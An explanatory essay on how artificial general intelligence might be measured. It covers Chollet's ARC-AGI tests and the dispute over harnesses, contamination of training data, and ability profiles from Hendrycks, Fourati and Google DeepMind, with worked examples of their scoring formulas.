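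The central theorem states that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. This shows that generality depends on the tasks, but nobody proposes to test AGI on a single repeated task. The theorem doesn't show that an agent would get different verdicts on two broad and reasonable sets of tasks.

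A second theorem concerns fragility. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make an agent fail the definition, but the proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose an agent may fail 5% of tasks and currently fails none. Replacing 1% of the tasks with one it can't do leaves it passing 99%, and it fails the definition only if the replacement exceeds 5%. Replacing about 0.1% could be enough for an agent that already failed 4.9%, but any pass mark is this sensitive for agents close to it.

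The theorem on robustness has a similar gap, because its proof works only when the robustness condition allows no failures. The theorem is supposed to show that an agent fails the condition if some change, such as rewording the questions, makes it noticeably worse on any share of tasks above zero. But the condition allows failures on a share of tasks up to a set limit. If the limit is 5% and rewording hurts performance on 1% of tasks, the agent passes.

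Majumdar claims that no computer program, including the agent itself, can reliably certify that an agent is AGI. He bases this on Rice's theorem, under which no program can always determine correctly, from the code of any given program, whether that program has a particular (non-trivial) pattern of behaviour. But the theorem is about programs that may run for ever, and Majumdar's agents have limited resources. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit, an examiner can run the agent on all of them.

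Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a perfect test for all programs, and examiners can still gather good evidence about a particular one. For example, the theorem implies that no program can always tell whether another program sorts lists correctly, yet programmers prove that particular sorting programs work. An examiner can test an AI system on tasks drawn at random from an agreed distribution. If the system succeeds on 300 in a row, the examiner can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of such tasks.

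Evaluators still need to state the tasks and their weights, because the weights can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of writing tasks, 90% of coding tasks and 10% of design tasks, while model B succeeds on 60% of each. Model A has the higher average as long as design makes up less than 37.5% of the total weight. Above that, model B is ahead. Each developer could choose a defensible weighting under which its own model wins.

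Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If A's successor scored 95%, 92% and 30%, it would beat A under every weighting of the three groups. An evaluator can therefore show that a new model has improved across a stated range of work without deciding how much each kind of work should count. The result would not cover work outside the three groups, such as nursing or repairing a roof.

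## Tests of how efficiently a system learns something new

A developer who knows which tasks are in a test can train a system for them, so even a long and carefully weighted list of tasks may measure preparation. François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen. ARC Prize now runs three tests based on this idea. By November 2026 the best language models scored above 95% on all three, though on the newest they did so only with settings chosen by their developers. Small programs that can only solve puzzles have also done surprisingly well on the two older tests.

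### How developers can buy skill

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can give a system skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did for chess, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

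A more extreme case would be a program that stores millions of game positions, each with a good move. Given a new position, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored positions it would play superbly, but adding more would never help it with a different game.

Psychologists in the 1970s expected a champion chess program to need planning, memory and several kinds of learning, because people use all of these to play chess. Deep Blue won without most of them. A person's skill at chess is some evidence of wider ability, since they had to learn it with an ordinary brain in limited time. The same skill in a program is much weaker evidence, because its developers may have found a shortcut.

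Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. For a single task, a simplified version of the formula is:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Priors | Useful knowledge of the task that the system has before it starts learning |
| Experience | Useful information that it receives while learning |
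| Generalisation difficulty | The share of the solution that goes beyond what the training situations required, from 0 to 1 |

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.4 and the other needs 0.9, their efficiencies are 1.0 and 0.5. If a developer trains a system on the exact hands in the test, the generalisation difficulty and the system's efficiency score both fall to zero, even if it plays well.

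The full formula averages over many tasks and measures each term with Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate universal intelligence. Priors are also hard to estimate for a model trained on much of the internet.

Chollet thinks that even people are not general in an absolute sense. They are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet therefore measures generality against the range of tasks that people can handle.

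*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The objection is fair, because a doctor who has become slow to learn can still make diagnoses that a quick student could not, and most people would call that intelligent too.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

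Chollet released the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns one grid into the other. The test-taker has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid.

The puzzles are designed to control each term in the formula. They require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting, which children typically acquire before age four. Solvers see only a few examples of each puzzle's rule, which limits their experience. To keep the generalisation difficulty high, every puzzle has a different rule, and ARC Prize keeps the puzzles used for official scores private.

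*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but often combines several rules, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize tested its puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved. The claim that humans can solve 100% of them is therefore about the whole group, and a typical person working alone would score less.

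Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a program adjusts a neural network on each new puzzle's examples before answering. Language models trained only to predict text did badly, but OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did much better.

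ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have lost most of their value for comparing the best models. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries from 2026 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions on what the controls do or how to win, and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then carry out a plan. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

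ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and withheld 110. It tests commercial models on 55 of the withheld games, which it calls semi-private because they pass through the companies' servers, and uses the other 55 for competitions. The private games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics by design.

For the human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play the games in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

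The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people playing for the first time:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. If the baseline is 10, an AI that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A player can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but ARC Prize limits the bonus so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

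This formula combines success with efficiency, and the resulting scores can be surprising. An agent that matches the baseline on four of five levels and fails the last scores 67%. An agent that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores 25%.

The scoring method also makes 100% hard for people to reach. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Some testers gave up, and the squaring lowered the scores of those who finished slowly. An AI that scores 60% may therefore already do better than most people would.

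### From under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, and the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows too long.

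The table combines ARC Prize's launch results, its later scores, and the scores Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. All are for the semi-private games.

| Model | Date of result, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
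| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists a best score of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness that produced it. The score almost certainly came from the adapter, because it is so far above the model's standard result.

The standard column is the better measure of how much the models themselves have changed, because every company's models use the same interface. Even in that column, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. The ranking also depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but is slightly behind with the adapter.

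The early models saw what was happening on the screen but drew the wrong conclusions from it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% with the standard harness. In a painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six moves how to turn a container and pour from it, but never worked out that it should turn the container first. GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar game for the arcade game Breakout. Opus also finished one level while believing that a click teleported its character, then failed the next level, which relied on the real rule. A player can evidently pass a level without understanding the game, which is a good reason to give later levels more weight.

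### GPT-6 Astra's results

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before each move, and published the scores below in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

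The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter. It matters a great deal with the standard harness, though Astra scored twice as high there with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, the low scores in the standard-harness column are largely due to the loss of earlier reasoning.

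With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline is the median for people who finished the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it learned to win, and acknowledges that this was wrong for the best models.

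Astra's notes help explain the result. It recorded each game's rules in its own compact shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often lacked a usable set of rules like this.

The score measures how efficiently a system uses experience and doesn't count how much it thinks. Astra's 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. This difference would matter to a company choosing between a person and a model, although the price of computing could fall without the model learning any better.

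The ARC-AGI-3 score also doesn't account for what a model learned before the test. If a developer had trained a model on thousands of similar games, Chollet's formula would count that training as priors and lower the model's score, whereas its ARC-AGI-3 score would not be reduced. ARC Prize can make its private games unlike the public ones, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

### The dispute over harnesses

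At first, ARC Prize refused to use special harnesses for official scores. It argued that an AGI shouldn't need outside help designed for the task, and that a score achieved with a clever harness partly reflects its builders' intelligence. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the standard harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with both.

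ARC Prize took this as proof that gains from a harness don't carry over to unseen games. The example doesn't prove that, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the Duke harness did help on an unseen game, though not reliably.

OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the standard harness understated what its models could do. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of that record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, which keep the reasoning and condense old material. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

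Purpose-built harnesses raised scores much further. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% on the public games for GPT-5.6 Sol running in NVIDIA's agent software. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99%. When a game went badly, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

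These results show that the models could do much more than their standard scores suggested. But the results are poor evidence of learning something new, because anyone can study the public games in advance. ARC Prize made this point by releasing a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

The Provider Adapter harness contains no advice about the games, and a customer using the model for accounting would have the same settings. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard score compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

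The adapter score compares AI with people more fairly than the standard score does, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who lost that memory after every move would also do badly. The standard score is still useful for measuring how well a model decides what to write down, which matters in any job too long to fit in the model's memory.

### Programs that only solve puzzles

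If high scores required general intelligence, no narrow program should get them. Several have done quite well on the two older tests.

The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises a draft answer. It has 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about one two-hundredth as many as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and starts from random values for each puzzle, so everything it learns about grids comes from that puzzle. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network for an hour and a half on one graphics card. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples.

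| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| AlexNot | Not reported | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The systems didn't all attempt the same set of puzzles, so small differences in their scores mean little. None of the four specialised systems could write a letter or answer a history question, yet two solved nearly half the puzzles in a test that large language models had failed for years. Specialised systems at first seemed unable to solve the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal reports that in 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on one set of them.

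A narrow program has beaten language models at a version of the games. The best system in a summer 2025 trial of ARC-AGI-3 was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried those first. It scored 12.58% with its own software. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people played the trial games and most succeeded. When the full test came out, the leading language models scored less than 1% with the standard harness, although the games were different.

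These results are consistent with Chollet's theory. CompressARC learns from three examples with almost no built-in knowledge, so it is an efficient learner by his definition. But Chollet defines efficiency over a stated range of tasks, which for CompressARC is coloured-grid puzzles. An ARC score measures efficiency only within the test's format, so evidence of efficiency on a wider range of tasks has to come from elsewhere.

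### What the offline competition showed

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition in which entries must run without internet access, so competitors can't use commercial models such as GPT or Claude. In 2024 it began offering a grand prize for solving 85% of the private puzzles. The best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. In December 2026, four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the separate competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using its own harness.

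An entry that runs offline can still use a general model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general language model with 176 billion parameters that anyone can download. Frieder compressed the model to fit the competition's computers. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several copies of the model write and test programs that might produce the right grid, and another copy reviews their work. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent keeps files of rules it has confirmed and ideas it has ruled out. On the public leaderboard, the entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness.

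Frieder didn't train the model on the test games but designed nearly everything around it for these two tests. The score therefore reflects both a broad model and an engineer's knowledge of the task. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, which was ARC Prize's original objection to special harnesses.

### Familiarity with the test

Commercial models may also have had an advantage. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model referred in its reasoning to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the prompt did not mention ARC or match numbers with colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

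Knowing the colour codes doesn't give a model the answers, which were private. The bigger worry is that a developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. If the model practises on millions of these puzzles, one might closely resemble a private puzzle. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, accidentally or deliberately, but can't tell how much it raised scores.

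In early 2026, when leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, ARC Prize argued that AI was still short of AGI. Its argument was that reasoning models do well where they have plenty of relevant knowledge and a computer can check their answers, while people can reason about things they know little about. Later results weaken this argument considerably, because general models now learn the private games with fewer actions than people need, and those games differ from the public ones by design. But the 25 public games had been available for more than five months when Astra appeared, which was long enough for developers to generate thousands of imitations and train on them.

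A test of novelty is most informative on the day it comes out. In a case closer to that ideal, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, though, so the model may have learned a lot about the original from its training data.

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 can therefore mean different things. When a program built for the test gets 90%, it shows that its designers understood the test. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 95.8% without having been rebuilt for the puzzles, and it also succeeds at many other tasks, including writing software and doing office work. Together, these results are good evidence of breadth. Most of that evidence comes from the variety of the other tasks, but the ARC score shows that the model can also learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

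### Learning from repeated play

Most people finish an ARC-AGI-3 game within minutes, so it can't show whether a system gets better with practice over a longer period. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test this. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game about exploring a wilderness, and the benchmark measures whether they improve from one attempt to the next.

A system's skill at a task is different from its ability to improve with practice. Suppose one model scores 60 on each of ten attempts at a game, while another starts at 20 and rises steadily to 50. The first would do better on an ordinary benchmark because its average is higher, but only the second has learned from playing. An employer might prefer the second for a job that lasts a year.

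As of July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience in the game. This is consistent with how language models work, since their parameters normally stay fixed after training. A model can keep what it learns from a game only in its notes or in the conversation, and to write a useful note it has to identify which of hundreds of decisions caused a defeat. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, by contrast, the player usually sees the effect of an action at once.

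The result predates GPT-6 Astra, whose rules and notes were a large part of its success at ARC-AGI-3. Newer models might do much better at Earthborne Rangers, and Epoch AI intends the benchmark to detect any such improvement. A flat result in one game could also be due to too few attempts or too much luck in the cards rather than an inability to learn.

### Tests without a fixed answer

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, and again after Astra's result, that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The benchmark's games are small worlds in which the same action always has the same effect and every level has a definite goal, and most real projects have neither property.

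ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will cover what ARC Prize calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require a new idea rather than a known one. ARC Prize is also considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and self-improving AI.

These abilities will be much harder to score. A computer can check whether a grid is correct or a level is finished, but it can't easily judge whether an idea is new and worth having. Human judges could, but they would disagree, as GDPval's graders did over ordinary office work. ARC Prize would also need a new kind of human baseline. Its tests have always used tasks that ordinary people find fairly easy, and Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise a task that is easy for ordinary people but still hard for AI. Few ordinary people come up with an important new idea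 in a 90-minute session, so a model could fail a test of invention and still learn as well as most humans do.

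## Scoring AI against a profile of human abilities

The ARC tests concentrate on one ability, working out unfamiliar rules from a little experience. Another approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence, test an AI system on each, and compare the results with people's. This produces a profile instead of a single number. AI systems have so far had jagged profiles, scoring far above human level in some abilities and far below it in others. In one assessment, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

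A company can't improve its model's profile by cutting prices or hiring salespeople, and a program with one narrow skill will score poorly on most of the abilities. But the result depends on which abilities the profile includes, how evaluators combine the scores, and which people they compare the AI with.

### Grades of breadth

The Levels of AGI grid rates performance separately from breadth. A general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were "competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics. They therefore rated the models "emerging" overall and suggested that developers publish the mix of levels behind such a rating.

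Morris and colleagues described how a benchmark for the grid might work but didn't build one. Testers would keep adding tasks, including tests of whether a system can learn new skills and asks for help when it should. The proposed rules for passing are in tension. Finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system isn't AGI at a given level. But Morris and colleagues also expect the pass mark to be below 100%, so a system could pass while failing some of those tasks.

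The grid has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. A driverless car has to read traffic lights, plan a route and avoid pedestrians, but it counts as narrow, as does a program that only plays Go. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees, and propose six grades.

| Grade | What the agent can do | Examples |
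|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None given |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognition | None given |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None given |

AlphaGo and Waymo get different grades on this scale, but ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same grade, although Claude could also operate a web browser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference on other scales for an agent's autonomy, its effect on its surroundings and the complexity of its goals.

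G.3 also covers a very wide range of agents. If someone divided human cognition into 100 domains, an agent that could work in three of them and one that could work in 50 would both be at G.3. One more domain would move the second agent to G.4. To measure progress within a grade, evaluators need a list of domains and a score for each.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognitive abilities. Psychologists developed the theory from about a century of research in which they gave people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

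The "AGI score" gives each of ten broad abilities a maximum of 10 percentage points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (discovering a rule), two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what others know or believe), one for planning and one for adaptation.

Many of the tasks are versions of tests that psychologists give to people. The task for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule, learn only whether each choice was right, and have to notice when the rule changes. One question about theory of mind asks whether a shopper who picks up a closed can of crisps knows that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind but none for adaptation.

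| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

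The profile distinguishes gains in breadth from gains in skill better than the total score does. Of GPT-5's 30-point gain, 17 points came from three abilities for which GPT-4 scored zero, and the other 13 came from abilities GPT-4 already had to some extent. Ten of the 17 were for handling images and sound, so much of the new breadth came from new kinds of input and output. The scoring is coarse, however, and a zero doesn't always mean complete inability. GPT-4 scored zero for deduction, although it could solve easy logic puzzles.

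Each score also stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. OpenAI's later models have produced groundbreaking results in mathematics, but they can't score higher than GPT-5, which already got 10 out of 10. The profile therefore reveals weaknesses well but shows little about how far a system exceeds people.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to train for, because a model that has learned one dataset may fail a different test of the same ability. But graders can reach different totals for the same model.

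In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would almost certainly do better on some parts. For example, GPT-5 got two of the four points for induction, and the best model of 2026 solves nearly all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require that kind of reasoning. Adding two points to GPT-5's 57 would not reliably give that model's score, because its other abilities may also differ. A model with no points for long-term memory storage and full marks for everything else would score 90%.

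### Averages that hide a gap

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with that 90% score would have a form of amnesia that would severely limit it. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that takes weak abilities into account. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

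score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities. When p is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean, and strength in one ability fully makes up for weakness in another. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which penalises weaknesses more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

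Suppose a system scores 0.8 on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean is (9 × 0.8 + 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.73. The geometric mean is 0.8^0.9 × 0.1^0.1, or about 0.65, and the harmonic mean is 10 ÷ (9 ÷ 0.8 + 1 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.47. The table adds two possible improvements.

| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 0.8, one at 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
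| The weak ability rises to 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One strong ability rises to 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The arithmetic mean rises by the same amount whether the weak ability or a strong one improves. The harmonic mean rises by about 0.15 when the weak ability improves but hardly changes when a strong one does.

Fourati averages the results over every value of p from −1 to 1. On this integrated score, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (The 58% comes from the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper; a later version gives 57%.) Both models look much further from AGI, but the relative improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks larger, since GPT-5 scores more than three times as high as GPT-4 instead of about twice as high.

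These figures depend heavily on how zero scores are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with 0.0001%. If the replacement were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 39%, and its integrated score from 24% to about 36%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish an ability of 0.0001% from one of 1%, so the 24% is partly arbitrary.

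Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and one can rise without the other. A later model scored above 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but any model with no long-term memory storage would have an integrated score of at most about 38%, even with full marks for everything else.

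Some people have severe gaps too. Surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison almost unable to form lasting new memories, but his IQ remained above average. A blind person might score zero for visual processing. A strict measure would rate both as having very little general intelligence, which seems plainly wrong. Still, Molaison needed care for the rest of his life, which shows how severely a memory gap can limit a person. The ten separate scores show both a person's strengths and gaps, while any single total understates one or the other.

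### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a different list of ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- Perception
- Generation, meaning the production of speech, text or actions
- Attention
- Learning
- Memory
- Reasoning
- Metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- Executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties to work together. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on computer hardware, but Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure it in every area.

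The proposed testing has three stages. In the first, evaluators give the AI system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an outside organisation should check them. They should also vary in format and difficulty, and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it has finished secondary school. Evaluators then calculate what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms on each faculty. If it does better than 620 out of 1,000 people on the attention tasks, it is at the 62nd percentile for attention.

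Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true only of each faculty separately, because the people it matches on one faculty may not be the people it matches on another. Suppose human scores follow bell curves and the correlation between every pair of faculties is 0.5. Only about 9% of people would then score below the median on all ten, so an AI exactly at the median would beat only them on every faculty. But the standard is more demanding than it sounds, because only another 9% would score above the median on all ten.

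Burnell and colleagues' example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Existing benchmarks left large gaps, especially for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, the researchers announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests for those five faculties.

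The contest produced a variety of new tests. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* (zxsimon) describes entering a test of metacognition and then winning a prize, with a teammate, for a test of executive functions. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026) describes another entry for executive functions and explains that the contest was meant to help distinguish reasoning from recall of training data.

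One metacognition entry, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), gave seven models 100 questions each, three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.53, and the small open model Gemma-3-27B came last with 0.30. These scores rank the models but don't show how they compare with people. The best model would be above the human median if a typical adult scored 0.5, but far below it if a typical adult scored 0.9. A contest for new tests contributes to the first stage of the framework, but a profile still requires a representative human sample.

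### Whether machines share the human structure

CHC theory describes patterns in people that allow a short test to reveal a broad ability. For example, a large vocabulary is some evidence that a person learns easily, because people who grow up hearing similar words differ in how many they retain. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its vocabulary is much weaker evidence of how easily it learns.

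A machine can also have one ability while lacking another that people would need to acquire it. Someone who had never been able to form lasting memories couldn't have learned calculus. GPT-5 gets full marks for calculus and none for memory storage, because training put the mathematics into its parameters, which normally stay fixed afterwards.

Researchers could check whether AI abilities group together as human ones do by giving the same tests to many models. If the grouping is the same, scores on two tests of visual processing should usually correlate more strongly than scores on a visual test and a reasoning test. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only two models, which is too few to tell, because any two tests on which the models' scores differ will have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Epoch AI found a common factor across benchmarks, but one strong factor could exist even if AI abilities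 didn't divide into these ten.

Morris and colleagues had already warned that psychological tests may not measure the same thing in computers as in people, and said researchers should check this first. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may not matter for AI, and present their list as a starting point. They rate what a system achieves regardless of how, so they don't base their memory tests on the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, which describes human brains and may not suit machines.

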